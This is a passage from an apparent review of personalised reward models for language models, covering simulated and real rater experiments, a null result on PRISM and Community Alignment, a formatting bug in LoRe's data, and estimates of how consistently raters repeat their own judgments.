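This doesn't mean developers should collect only one choice per rater. The bound applies to a judge fixed in advance, and a single choice is compatible with almost any taste, so it would be very hard to learn from such data how raters differ. When Barreto and colleagues extend the analysis to a judge selected by training, the bound also grows with the flexibility of the candidate models. Personal weights add flexibility that has no benefit if all raters agree, so in that case a shared judge is the better choice.

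### Experiments with simulated raters

Barreto and colleagues tested the method on 60,829 training examples from UltraFeedback, the source of the answers in the persona study. They invented the raters. Each one likes or dislikes each of thirteen measurable properties of a text, such as its length, its share of adverbs, its alliteration or how many of its words are synonyms of words in the prompt. Each rater likes any given property with a probability of 70%. The judge never sees the thirteen properties and has to learn its own features, 32 of them in the main comparison, from the choices of 60 raters. The researchers then fitted weights for 500 new raters and predicted their choices on new pairs:

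| Choices from the new rater | Accuracy of the personal judge |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

A shared judge gets 62.6%. Ten choices from one person are enough to clearly improve on that, and thirty give most of the benefit, but with five or fewer the shared judge is better.

The features have to come from training that distinguishes between raters. When Barreto and colleagues refitted only the last layer of the ordinary shared reward model to each new rater's ten choices, accuracy was 62.9%, hardly different from the shared judge's. Presumably the shared model had discarded the information on which raters differ. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, two large models from 2024, scored close to chance when shown the ten choices. The researchers suspect that those models applied their own standard for a good answer, which has little to do with adverbs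 or alliteration.

These raters apply fixed weights to a fixed list of properties and never make a mistake, so the model's main assumptions are true by construction. The experiment is good evidence that the procedure can find hidden tastes of this form from a few dozen choices, but it doesn't test whether people have such tastes.

In another, somewhat more realistic experiment, Barreto and colleagues used existing reward models as raters, eight for the UltraFeedback dataset and ten for PersonalLLM. They trained on all but one reward model, then fitted a personal judge to the remaining one using 50 of its choices. In most cases the personal judge matched or clearly beat the shared one. But the researchers kept only examples on which at least three of the reward models disagreed with the majority, which removes much of the shared preference that makes a shared judge hard to beat. Each reward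 model also represents an average of many people. The researchers conjecture that real individuals would differ more and that the personal judge's advantage would grow. That is possible, but individuals are also noisier than averages.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested their version on people. Each of 28 volunteers made 15 choices, and the program used the fitted weights to steer GPT-4o's answers. The volunteers preferred the steered answers to GPT-4o's default ones 67% of the time, with a confidence interval from 57.4% to 76.6%. This is encouraging, since 15 choices take only a few minutes. However, default answers are a weak baseline for this purpose, because the volunteers might also have preferred answers steered by a shared judge, or by another volunteer's weights, to the default ones.

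### Caution when a rater has made few choices

The poor results with five choices or fewer are a problem, because many users will never make more. One remedy, from Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) in *One Adapts to Any*, is to train a set of initial weights together with the shared features, so that one or a few small corrections are enough to fit a new user.

Another remedy is to track how uncertain the weights are. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) represents a user as a probability distribution over an abstract space of tastes. A network converts each of the user's past choices into an estimate of the user's position in that space, with a variance. The program then combines the estimates, giving more weight to those with a smaller variance. For example, in one dimension, if one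 choice gives an estimate of 1 with a variance of 1, and another gives 0 with a variance of 4, the combined estimate is 0.8 with a variance of 0.8.

The same space contains a small number of "preference bases", usually eight or twelve, which all users share. Each basis is also a distribution, and each has its own reward function. The closer a user's distribution is to a basis, the more weight that user's judge puts on the basis, and the weights add up to one. To compare two answers, the judge computes the weighted average μ of the reward differences under the bases, and their weighted variance s². The probability that the user picks the first answer is then:

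P = 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z = μ / √(1 + πs²/8)

Suppose a user's judge puts two thirds of its weight on a basis that scores the first answer higher by 2, and one third on a basis that scores the second higher by 1. Then μ is 1 and s² is 2. The Bradley–Terry rule would give a 73% probability that the user prefers the first answer, but this formula gives 68% because the bases' scores differ. If all the weight were on one basis, s² would be zero and the two rules would give the same probability. During training, the same formula reduces the influence of comparisons on which the bases' scores conflict.

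This caution affects how confident the judge is but not which answer it prefers, because dividing μ by a positive number never changes its sign. The combined variance falls with every extra choice, even when the choices seem to contradict one another. If all the bases had the same variance, the user's own variance would have no effect on the weights. Whether a user with few choices gets cautious predictions therefore depends on what the network has learned, and has to be checked.

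Lee and colleagues measured calibration error, the typical gap between the probability a judge gives and how often it turns out to be right. On PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries rated chatbot answers, the error fell from 0.084 for a shared reward model to 0.027 for their method. On TL;DR, a set of people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, it fell from 0.135 to 0.076 with 100 training choices per rater, but rose slightly, from 0.116 to 0.122, with 150. That fits the idea that the method helps most when data are scarce, though a comparison of two settings is weak evidence.

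The accuracy gains for raters who were absent from training were as follows. PersonalLLM here means simulated users, each a different mixture of ten reward models, in the setting where the users differ most:

| Dataset | New raters | Choices from each | Shared judge | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM | 1,000 simulated | 9 | 90.5% | 95.1% |
| TL;DR (150 training choices) | 20 people | 50 | 60.4% | 62.4% |
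| PRISM | 623 people | About 10 | 60.2% | 61.6% |

The gain is 4.6 points for simulated users and between one and two points for people. Results for people varied by roughly half a point to a point between training runs. Adding personal weights did not guarantee a gain. On the same simulated users, four earlier personalised methods averaged between 86.6% and 89.0% over old and new users, below the shared judge's 90.4%.

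It's also unclear how much of the gain on real raters comes from knowing the rater. When Lee and colleagues replaced their cautious training formula with the ordinary one and kept the personal parts, average accuracy on PRISM fell from 61.8% to 58.2%, below the shared judge's 60.1%. That 3.6-point drop is larger than the full method's 1.7-point lead over the shared judge. Swapping in another rater's choices would help settle this, but the paper reports no such test.

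### Why the other raters have to differ

Everything so far relies on good shared features. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, proves a theorem about when a system can learn these features efficiently. The condition is that the raters' weights are varied enough.

Suppose the brevity and warmth example has only two raters, one with weights of 2 and 1 and the other with weights of 4 and 2. Both care twice as much about brevity as about warmth. Their choices depend only on twice the brevity plus the warmth, so a system that mistook 1 point of brevity for 2 points of warmth would predict them perfectly. The mistake would matter only for raters with a different ratio. Adding one rater with weights of 1 and −1, who likes brevity and dislikes warmth, would therefore reveal it, while adding a hundred more with the two-to-one ratio would not.

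In general, Kang shows that it is enough for the raters' weights to span the feature space, so that any error in the features changes somebody's rewards. The exact condition is a little weaker, because it covers only errors that could change which answer is best for some user. A panel from one office could meet this condition, while a demographically diverse panel from fifty countries could fail it if its members all made the same trade-offs.

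Kang measures success by regret, the reward a user loses when the system recommends the answer it currently ranks highest instead of the user's true favorite. If the condition holds, a simple system that always trusts its latest estimates keeps its total expected regret below a fixed limit however long it runs. If the condition fails, every learner in a broad class accumulates regret at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds. Similarly, when data is collected in advance from varied raters, the number of choices needed grows only with log(1/ε), where ε is the expected regret the developer will accept, so each tenfold cut in ε requires about the same number of extra choices.

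The theorem relies on strong assumptions. Users' rewards must have exactly the form φ · w, their choices must follow the Bradley–Terry rule or its extension to longer lists, and the system must be able to represent the true features. For every user and prompt, the best answer must also beat all others by at least a fixed margin. Kang defends this last condition by arguing that people's choices between nearly equal answers are unreliable anyway, and suggests treating imperceptible differences as ties. The theorem also covers only a fixed group of users who all contribute data, so it doesn't directly apply to a new user with a dozen choices.

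A fixed limit can also be high. Kang's simulation had ten users and ten features, and the system learned both the features and the weights from scratch. Fewer than 2% of rounds involved a substantial loss, but the last error came after about 103,000 rounds in the best of three runs, or some 10,000 choices per user, and after about 380,000 rounds in the worst. The theorem supports the claim that shared features can be learned from varied people, but the claim that a few dozen choices are then enough for a new person still depends on experiments like those of Barreto and colleagues.

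### What the case takes for granted

A personal judge can only represent tastes that its features cover. If no training rater cared about gentle humor, the features may not capture it, and no choice of weights will recover the preferences of a new rater who does. This problem is worse with a fixed list of criteria. In data from hotel guests and peer reviewers, Kitch and Shah found that no function of the criteria scores could explain a large part of the variation in overall scores. They suggest adding information from the reviews' text. Learned features have access to the text, which should help, but only with differences that appeared among the training raters.

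The evidence from real data is mixed. Eldagla and colleagues recovered an artificial preference they had planted in PRISM's data, raising held-out accuracy from 54% to 83%, but found no reliable gain from fitting the participants' own preferences. Each person had evidently made enough choices to recover a strong preference that the features captured. The participants' own preferences may be weaker, or the features may not capture them.

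The model also assumes that a person applies the same weights each time. Someone who wants short answers to factual questions and long ones to personal questions has no single weight for length, unless some feature accounts for the kind of question. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) partly supports the assumption. It found stable differences among 1,396 PRISM participants in how they weighed several concrete features, above all length. Participants who had asked for shorter answers, even in earlier conversations, gave length less weight in their ratings.

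But most participants had only about six conversations, too few for Chen and colleagues to estimate individual weights well. Adding personal information improved the prediction of held-out choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a stronger model of what participants had in common improved it by 1.11 points.

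## The case that the judge mostly learns what raters share

Chen and colleagues' result fits the more sceptical view that a judge trained on real people's choices predicts those choices almost entirely from preferences the raters share, even when it has separate weights for each rater. The most direct evidence comes from Eldagla and colleagues, who built a judge whose rater-specific part they could switch off.

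### Two datasets that record who made each choice

To test this view, researchers need many choices from each of many people, with each choice labeled to show who made it. Two large public datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, provide this.

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *PRISM-X* that PRISM collected 68,371 ratings in 2023 from 1,500 people in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Each participant wrote an opening prompt, rated answers from up to four models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and continued the conversation with the model they had rated highest. The researchers told the models to keep answers under 50 words so that length would not affect the ratings.

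*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced the Community Alignment dataset, which covers about 15,000 people in five countries, and reports a median of 26 conversations and 67 comparisons per person. The instructions asked people to follow their own opinion instead of an external rubric. The collectors also chose candidate answers using what Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, calls negatively correlated sampling, which makes the answers differ more than independent samples would. Individual preferences should therefore be at least as easy to find in this dataset as in any other.

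Eldagla and colleagues used data from 1,029 people in PRISM, with 15,754 held-out pairs of answers and a median of 15 per person. From Community Alignment they took 200 English-language raters who each had at least 50 usable pairs, with a median of 225. One turn of a conversation can yield several pairs, so the researchers held out whole turns. For the same reason, 225 pairs contain less information than 225 separate judgments would.

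### A judge with a removable personal part

The method is called Reward Basis Decomposition. It starts from Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, an existing reward model, which turns a prompt and an answer into a list of 4,096 numbers called an embedding. A reward is a weighted sum of these numbers, and a set of 4,096 weights is called a direction. The method leaves the embeddings as they are and learns a small number of directions, between 1 and 20, which form the columns of a table V. User u's reward is then:

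r_u(x, y) = e(x, y) · V w_u, where w_u = w̄ + δ_u

Here e(x, y) is the embedding of prompt x and answer y. This is the earlier model of shared features and personal weights, except that each user u's weights are now the sum of a population part w̄, which is the same for everyone, and a personal part δ_u. Suppose V has one direction for brevity and one for warmth, w̄ is (2, 1), and one user's δ_u is (−3, 0). This user's weights are then (−1, 1), so the user likes long, warm answers. If the researchers set δ_u to zero, the judge will treat the user as someone who likes short, warm answers.

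The split would mean little if a taste that everyone shares could end up in the personal parts. Penalties prevent this. Training minimises the usual Bradley–Terry loss plus

λ_pop ‖V w̄‖² + λ_δ · average over users of ‖V δ_u‖²

where the double bars stand for the length of a direction. The researchers chose the strengths on validation data and settled on 0.01 for λ_pop and 10 for λ_δ. Storing a common taste in everybody's personal part therefore costs a thousand times as much as storing it once in w̄.

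### Removing the personal part

On Community Alignment, the full judge predicted about 67% of held-out choices, 3 percentage points more than the original Skywork model. Eldagla and colleagues then set every δ_u to zero, which removed the judge's user-specific part. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.0007 (standard deviation 0.0019) across several numbers of directions and five training runs, or about six of the 9,010 held-out pairs. The gain over the original model therefore came from the part that all users share.

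On both datasets, a direction fitted to one rater predicted that rater's choices no better than a direction fitted to another rater did.

The researchers checked several ways the method itself could have caused this result. The penalty on the personal parts might have been too strong, since the value they had chosen, 10, was the largest in their original search. They tried nine strengths from 0 to 16, and the personal parts contributed nothing measurable at any of them. With no penalty, the contribution was −0.0012 ± 0.0024.

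There was also no gain among the 141 people with at least 200 pairs, or among the 37 with at least 250, which suggests that the problem wasn't that most raters had made too few choices.

The personal parts might also have had trouble competing with the shared part during training. So the researchers fitted the model to 140 people, froze V and w̄, and fitted only a new δ_u to each of 60 people whom the model had never seen. This is the situation in which Barreto and colleagues got a gain of about 8 points from ten choices by an artificial rater. With real people the results were:

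| Pairs from the new rater | Shared direction only | With a fitted personal part | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

Personal fitting never helped, and with few pairs it probably did slight harm, as expected if δ_u was mostly fitting noise. The shared direction beat the original Skywork model by 2.9 points on these new people, about as much as on the people whose data it was trained on.

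A different kind of experiment also supports this. Kirk and colleagues invited 530 PRISM participants back and had them talk to several models without telling them which was which. After the first answer, participants favored the model tuned to their own ratings in 31.8% of trials and the model tuned on everyone's pooled ratings in 28.5%. Most of the improvement over an untuned model came from the pooled data.

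### What the raters share

If the shared direction is a common preference, separate groups of raters should produce the same one. Eldagla and colleagues split 941 Community Alignment raters into two halves and fitted a shared direction to each. The direction from one half predicted 67.0% of the other half's choices, compared with 67.2% for the other half's own direction. The two directions' 4,096 weights were not very similar (their cosine was 0.37), but their scores for the held-out pairs correlated at 0.92.

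There is good evidence that people share a preference, but much weaker evidence about what it consists of. The researchers had a language model write pairs of answers that differed in one named quality, and used the average difference between their embeddings as that quality's direction. The shared direction was closer than chance to the directions for 7 of 11 qualities, including confidence, helpfulness and fluency, but the overlaps were tiny, with cosines below 0.08. When a different language model wrote the pairs, the direction for "repetition" was roughly reversed.

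A direction shared by raters in one dataset does not necessarily carry over to another. The direction from PRISM predicted 59.8% of held-out choices on Community Alignment, compared with 63.6% for the original Skywork model. The two datasets differ in their raters, prompts, answers and instructions to raters, and a shared direction can reflect any of these.

### Planted preferences as a check on the method

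A method may find no personal preferences because the raters have none that affect their choices, or because it fails to detect the ones they have. To tell these explanations apart, Eldagla and colleagues ran two positive controls, the usual test, in which researchers plant a known effect in the data and check that the method detects it.

For the first, they invented 60 personas, each with a few qualities it liked and a few it disliked out of ten. All of them judged the same pool of 1,200 answers. This detail matters. If each persona had its own answers, a single shared direction could do well by recognising which persona an answer was written for. The control contained 14,400 choices, or 240 per persona, close to the 225 of the median Community Alignment rater. On one split of the data, the results were:

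| Judge | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original Skywork model | 48% |
| One direction for everybody | 52% |
| The persona's own fitted direction | 91% |
| The persona's true direction | 100% |

A persona's own direction beat another persona's by an average of 40 points over four runs. On the real datasets, the difference was about zero.

This control also showed that the form of a judge can matter a lot. With a single direction and no negative weights, *LoRe* can't represent both a persona who likes a quality and one who dislikes it, and its accuracy was 51%. Reward Basis Decomposition got 89% with a single direction because it allows negative weights. LoRe caught up when it had two directions, because they can point opposite ways.

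The second control used PRISM's real answers. The researchers picked a direction, removed people's existing preferences along it, and added an artificial one, so that half of the users preferred more of the corresponding quality and half preferred less. With 15 pairs per user, held-out accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, and the method put 99% of users in the right group. Before the researchers added the artificial preference, users' own directions had scored 54%, slightly below the 57% for a common direction.

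The controls show that the method can work and that 15 pairs can be enough, but they are rather easy tests. The personas always judge consistently, and the researchers dropped pairs between which a persona was nearly indifferent. The personas also have almost no taste in common, so there is no strong shared preference for a personal direction to improve on.

In the PRISM control there are only two groups, so once the method has found the direction, it only has to learn which side each user is on. The planted preference was also very large. At the weaker of the two strengths listed, it was half as long as a typical difference between two answers' embeddings. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the component of such a difference along a random direction is typically about 1/64 of its length, because 64 is the square root of 4,096. The planted preference was therefore about 32 times as large as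 that component. A more informative control would have lowered the strength until the method failed, to show how weak a real preference has to be for the method to miss it.

Even with planted preferences, the method was poor at telling people apart. For roughly half of the personas, the fitted direction was closer to another persona's true direction than to the persona's own. This was still far better than chance, and better than LoRe. A judge can predict a persona's choices well from such a direction if the two personas have similar tastes. But a developer who inspects one person's fitted direction to learn what that person values could easily be misled.

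### A formatting error in LoRe's data

The null result seems to conflict with LoRe's published results on PRISM. The LoRe paper reports that, with fewer than four example choices from each new person, LoRe predicted 71.0% of new people's choices, while a shared model predicted 61.0%. A ten-point gain from so few examples would be remarkable, because in Barreto and colleagues' experiment even artificial raters who never made mistakes had to supply more than five choices before a personal judge beat the shared one.

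Eldagla and colleagues ran LoRe's public code and found an error in how it prepared the data. The code stored the answer a person chose as plain text and the rejected answer as a list. When it converted both to text for the reward model, the rejected answer came out wrapped in brackets and quotation marks. A judge could therefore pick the "preferred" answer in every pair by looking for the one without brackets. Testing on held-out data would not reveal the error, because the held-out pairs had the same brackets.

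With the error, held-out accuracy was about 98%. After the researchers formatted both answers the same way, it fell to about 59%, no better than the original Skywork model. They also corrected a second error. LoRe's training can pull its directions towards the reward model's own direction, but in place of that direction the code had loaded a column of weights from an unrelated internal layer.

LoRe did not publish the 98% figure. According to Eldagla and colleagues, LoRe's authors confirmed in private correspondence that the error had affected their published results, though it's unclear exactly how. If every pair in the published experiment had contained the brackets, the shared model should have detected them too and scored far above 61%. Either way, the ten-point gain on PRISM should not count as evidence that a handful of choices is enough. LoRe also reports gains for new raters on the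 TL;DR summaries, of 6.2 points in one setting and 2.4 in another. Eldagla and colleagues did not rerun that experiment.

### A benchmark that supports both sides

*Personalized RewardBench*, published in April 2026, uses pairs of answers that differ mainly in how well they meet one user's needs. It contains 2,830 questions, each from a different user and each with a list of what that user wanted from an answer. For each question, the language model Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met the user's criteria and one that deliberately avoided them. Human annotators rated the better answers 4.8 to 4.9 out of 5 on the personal criteria, and the worse ones 1.4 to 1.5.

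These pairs were designed to depend on personal criteria. If nothing else mattered, judges with no information about the user would be guessing, yet strong ones reach the 70–75% mentioned earlier. The best result in any of the three subject areas was 75.9%, about halfway between chance and a perfect score. In ordinary data, where answers also differ in overall quality, a judge that knows only the preferences people share should score even higher, and a developer could easily mistake it for one that has learned individual preferences.

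Part of this success may come from flaws in the pairs. Annotators also rated the worse answers about half a point lower on general helpfulness. A simple classifier that saw only how often an answer used words like "the" and "of" was right 61–65% of the time. The benchmark paper correctly presents this result as proof that style alone can't solve the task, but the result also means that 50% is the wrong baseline.

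The same benchmark also offers evidence for the opposite view. When the researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash the user's criteria, it picked the right answer in 97.8–99.1% of cases, and 23 to 25 points of that accuracy depended on knowing the user. Personal criteria can therefore matter a great deal, and a judge can apply them when it has them.

However, this oracle was the same model that had written the answers, and it had the list of criteria they were written to meet or avoid, so a near-perfect score was close to guaranteed. The score does not show that a judge could have learned the criteria from the user's past choices, and the benchmark can't test that because it has only one question per user. It also doesn't measure how often personal criteria decide between two answers in ordinary use. When the researchers added a user's earlier questions to the prompt, standard reward models did worse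 than with no information about the user. The researchers also trained a separate model to turn those questions into a list of likely criteria, which recovered the loss and often produced a gain.

### Predicting a group without any of its scores

A judge can agree well with people without containing information about any of them. In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 36 participants in China each give 310 ratings, judging how suitable ten kinds of advertisement would be at 31 places in chatbot answers. GPT-5 rated the same combinations from written instructions. It was given none of the participants' ratings, so it could not have learned anyone's taste, yet its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the participants' averages.

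For each participant, the researchers compared how closely that person's ratings and GPT-5's ratings correlated with the average of the other 35 people. GPT-5's correlation was higher for 29 of the 36 participants. Xu and colleagues suggest that language models learn to reflect aggregate preferences in training, while an individual's ratings also contain variation specific to that person.

This is a reason to distrust claims that a judge is "better than a human rater", since the comparison favors a judge with no idiosyncratic preferences. Beating a single rater is also not a very high standard. GPT-5 tracked the group about as well as the average of two randomly chosen participants did, and larger panels did considerably better.

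The correlation of about 0.66 between two averaged raters and the rest of the group also gives a rough estimate of how much the participants shared. If all raters share to the same degree, shared preference makes up only about 30% of the variance in one person's ratings, and the rest is individual taste, leniency and noise. Because the participants didn't repeat their ratings, we can't tell how much of the rest is taste. People may also agree less about advertisement placement than about what makes a good answer. But a judge that captures only what people share would poorly predict the ratings of any one of these 36 people, even if it predicted their average well.

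### Preferences that the test could miss

Eldagla and colleagues caution that the controls for their null result don't rule out weaker preferences, or preferences that real people's data encode differently from the planted ones. They also note that they tested only one underlying reward model.

Weak preferences are a serious possibility. If a rater picks the shorter of two otherwise equal answers six times in ten, a researcher would need about 100 such choices to distinguish this from a coin toss with reasonable confidence, because the standard error is then 5 points and the preference is two standard errors from 50%. This assumes the researcher already knows to look at length. PRISM has far fewer choices per person, and even the median rater in the Community Alignment sample barely has enough. PRISM's 50-word limit also made a preference about length harder to detect, although Chen and colleagues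 found that length was the main quality on which its participants differed.

The underlying reward model may be the bigger problem. Skywork's developers trained it to give everyone the same reward, so its embeddings may have lost information about qualities on which people disagree. A similar loss probably occurred when Barreto and colleagues refitted an ordinary reward model to artificial raters. Skywork's embeddings might not capture a real taste for dry humor, for example. Neither positive control can detect such a gap, because the researchers defined the planted preferences as directions in those embeddings, which guaranteed that the embeddings contained them.

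Some individual differences also disappear when researchers turn ratings into choices. Raj fitted a straight line for each of 1,394 PRISM participants to convert a shared reward model's reward into that person's score from 0 to 100. For people with few ratings, the method pulls the line towards the population's average. Fitting these lines reduced the typical error in predicting a person's scores by 8.6%, but pairwise accuracy stayed at 68.34% because a rising line never changes which of two answers scores higher.

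So PRISM does contain stable information about individuals that a test on pairs would miss, but most of it isn't useful for a personal judge. Adjusting only for how generously each person rated gave a 7.5% reduction, nearly the whole effect, and generosity doesn't affect which answer a person prefers. Only one of the 1,394 lines sloped downwards. The method pulls unusual slopes towards the average, so this understates how much people differ, but it suggests that very few participants had tastes opposed to the shared one.

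The TL;DR data would allow a better test. LoRe selected 40 people who had each labelled about 4,000 pairs of summaries, but trained on at most 150 pairs from each person. Someone could fit Reward Basis Decomposition to 2,000 pairs per person, once with Skywork's embeddings and once with features trained to distinguish between raters. A gain with Skywork's embeddings would suggest that the earlier null result came from too little data. If only the retrained features produced a gain, the embeddings would be the more likely cause. If neither did, the sceptics would have a much stronger case.

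## Evidence from real raters, and how far simulated ones stand in for them

Advocates and sceptics of personal judges disagree about whether real people's scores contain a stable individual signal that a judge can recover. The null results on PRISM and Community Alignment came from fitting personal weights to one reward model's embeddings, which may have lost the relevant information. PersonaJudge, which He and colleagues published in July 2026, avoids this problem by using a language model that reads the answers themselves, with examples of one rater's past judgments in its prompt.

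### A judge that reads one rater's past judgments

The raters were 32 professional annotators who judged conversations from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, each with two candidate answers. Twenty-one raters judged which answer was more helpful and 21 judged which was more harmless, with ten people doing both tasks. Each rater made 100 judgments per task, choosing either answer or "neutral", for a total of 4,200. Three raters judged each conversation, so the researchers could tell when one disagreed with the majority.

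The interface logged clicks, scrolling and pauses while the raters worked. Afterwards, each rater watched a replay of the session and explained aloud how they had understood the conversation and compared the answers.

The researchers set aside 40 of each rater's items as a source of examples and tested the model on the other 60. The model first predicted whether the rater had any preference and then, if so, which answer the rater preferred. They tested four language models with one, two, four or eight examples, accompanied by spoken reasons, interface logs, both or neither, for a total of 64 settings. The "base judge" is the same language model with no examples.

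| Predictor | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Base judge, average of four models | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| With the rater's examples, average of 64 settings | 48.0% | 51.0% |
| Always the rater's most frequent verdict | 49.9% | 46.8% |
| Best setting | 58.1% | 55.8% |

The best of the 64 settings used Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples and spoken reasons. It beat the same model's base judge by 9.9 points on harmlessness and 5.8 on helpfulness, though picking the best of so many settings probably inflates these gains somewhat. When He and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons, only three settings had a statistically significant gain on harmlessness, and none did on helpfulness.

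Averaged over the settings, using a rater's own examples scored 2.8 points higher on harmlessness and 4.4 points higher on helpfulness than using other raters' examples, but it did not reliably beat always guessing the rater's most frequent verdict. The best setting scored eight or nine points above that baseline, though the researchers report no significance test for this comparison.

The rule also had an advantage because it depends on how often the rater said "neutral". The judge's examples hid that rate, since the researchers balanced them between neutral verdicts and preferences where possible. A judge given both the examples and the rater's overall rate of neutral verdicts might do better than either the rule or a judge given only the examples, but the study didn't include one.

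When a rater disagreed with the majority, the model matched the rater's verdict 36–37% of the time, only slightly better than guessing. When the model also disagreed with the majority on these items, it picked the rater's verdict from the two remaining options 62–63% of the time. So the model recovers some of what distinguishes individual raters, but not much.

The model also missed much of what raters share. On items where at least two of the three raters agreed, the departure rates of 20% and 23% imply that two raters picked at random from the three would agree on about 60% of the harmlessness items and 53% of the helpfulness items. The model's average accuracy on the same items was 49% for harmlessness and 53% for helpfulness. Copying another person's verdict would therefore have predicted a rater's harmlessness judgments much better than the model did.

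### Harmlessness and helpfulness compared

Helpfulness judgments are the closest this study comes to non-safety preferences, since they can depend on detail, clarity or tone. On most measures, the model learned slightly more about individual raters from them than from harmlessness judgments. It did better with a rater's own examples than with other raters' examples for 20 of the 21 helpfulness raters, but for only 15 of the 21 harmlessness raters. It was also more likely to disagree with the majority on items where the rater did, by 15 points for helpfulness and 12 for harmlessness.

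The best setting's gain over the base judge was larger on harmlessness, but that may have little to do with views about harm. The raters chose "neutral" on 44% of the harmlessness items, perhaps often because neither answer was harmful, while the base judges chose it on about 1–2%. Examples with neutral verdicts could therefore improve accuracy simply by making the model choose "neutral" more often.

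Results for individual raters fit this explanation. Averaged over the kinds and numbers of examples, Claude 3.5's accuracy rose for all eight harmlessness raters whose preferences the base judge had predicted correctly less than 45% of the time. It fell for all eleven whose preferences the base judge had predicted correctly more than half the time. A model that had learned each rater's standard of harm should not have become worse at predicting most raters' preferences.

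Saying "neutral" seems to be partly a habit. Among the ten people who did both tasks, the rate of neutral verdicts on one task correlated at 0.73 with the rate on the other. The model's accuracy for a person on one task correlated at only 0.18 with its accuracy on the other, though ten people are too few to estimate either correlation precisely.

On helpfulness, the lead from using the rater's own examples barely grew, from 4.0 points with one example to 4.2 with eight. On harmlessness, it grew from nothing to about 4 points, as we would expect if the model were gradually learning about the rater. Two helpfulness raters had given so few neutral verdicts that the researchers removed the neutral option when simulating them, which gave the model information about those two that did not come from the examples. By a rough estimate, this explains less than a point of the helpfulness lead.

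Overall, a judge seems able to learn at least as much about an individual's view of helpfulness as about their view of harm. This gives no reason to expect that a judge would miss the non-safety preferences Faustino asked about.

### What spoken reasons add

Adding spoken reasons to the examples raised average accuracy by 1.6 points on harmlessness and 3.6 points on helpfulness, but only the helpfulness gain was statistically significant. Adding interface logs instead of reasons lowered accuracy on both tasks. He and colleagues suggest that reasons describe the rater's criteria in a form that a language model can use, whereas clicks relate to those criteria only indirectly.

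Raters took just under a minute to give a verdict and about five more to explain it, so eight explained examples took a rater around 45 minutes. The same person could give about 50 plain verdicts in that time. Extra verdicts might not help a judge that learns from examples in its prompt, because accuracy hardly rose between four examples and eight. But they could help a judge with personal weights, so a fair test would compare the two methods using the same amount of the rater's time.

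Raters may also not know their own reasons. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between AI answers and then justify each choice on a separate page. On a fifth of trials, that page secretly showed the answer they had rejected, labeled as the one they had selected. Participants missed 91% of these swaps. One had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer's name to Venus, then praised the accuracy of the swapped answer, which mistakenly called Lucifer a planet.

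Participants saw only one answer when they wrote their justifications, so the experiment partly measures memory. Raters in PersonaJudge watched a replay of what they had done, which should prevent such errors. But they could still have invented plausible reasons for a real choice. A person who picked an answer because it agreed with them might sincerely say it was clearer.

A reason that a rater invents can still help a judge if it correlates with what the rater chooses next. Specific comments seem more useful than general ones. PRISM participants' requests for shorter answers matched how much weight they gave to length, but Chen and colleagues found that the participants' stated priorities among seven broad qualities, such as factuality and creativity, did not predict that weight.

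Reasons can help even when no person supplied them. In *Through the Judge's Eyes* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads an item and writes several lines of reasoning, each ending in a score. The researchers keep one that reaches the human rater's score and use the kept reasoning to train another model or to rewrite the scoring instructions. Both uses improved agreement with human scores. Generating reasons is much cheaper than recording people, but because generated reasons also help, better predictions are not evidence that the reasons are the rater's actual ones. Replacing the raters' spoken reasons in PersonaJudge with generated ones that lead to the same verdicts would test how much of its gain came from the raters' own thinking.

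### How often people repeat their own judgments

PersonaJudge's noise ceiling is unknown because the study did not retest its raters. Existing benchmarks also lack data on how well human raters agree with themselves, according to *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025).

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) reports a small retest of raters. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. One answer in each pair drew on stored facts about the participant and the other did not. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The rate was 74% when they had first judged an answer "much better" and 59% when they had judged it "slightly better".

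To turn this into a noise ceiling, suppose that on every pair a person has a favorite and picks it with probability p each time. Two independent judgments then agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

This equals 0.68 when p is 0.8. A perfect judge would always predict the favorite, so it would be right 80% of the time.

A ceiling of 80% is the highest consistent with 68% agreement. The true ceiling is probably lower, because people are likely to be firmer about some pairs than others. At the other extreme, a person might be completely firm on 36% of the pairs and choose at random on the other 64%. Their two judgments would still agree 68% of the time (0.36 + 0.32), but a perfect judge would also be right only 68% of the time. The ceiling is therefore between 68% and 80%.

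These limits are rough. With 75 comparisons, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 78%. The count also includes changes from a preference to "about the same" as failures to repeat, so outright reversals were probably rarer than 32%, which would raise the ceiling. PersonaJudge's three-way verdicts would have a different ceiling, which we can't calculate from these figures.

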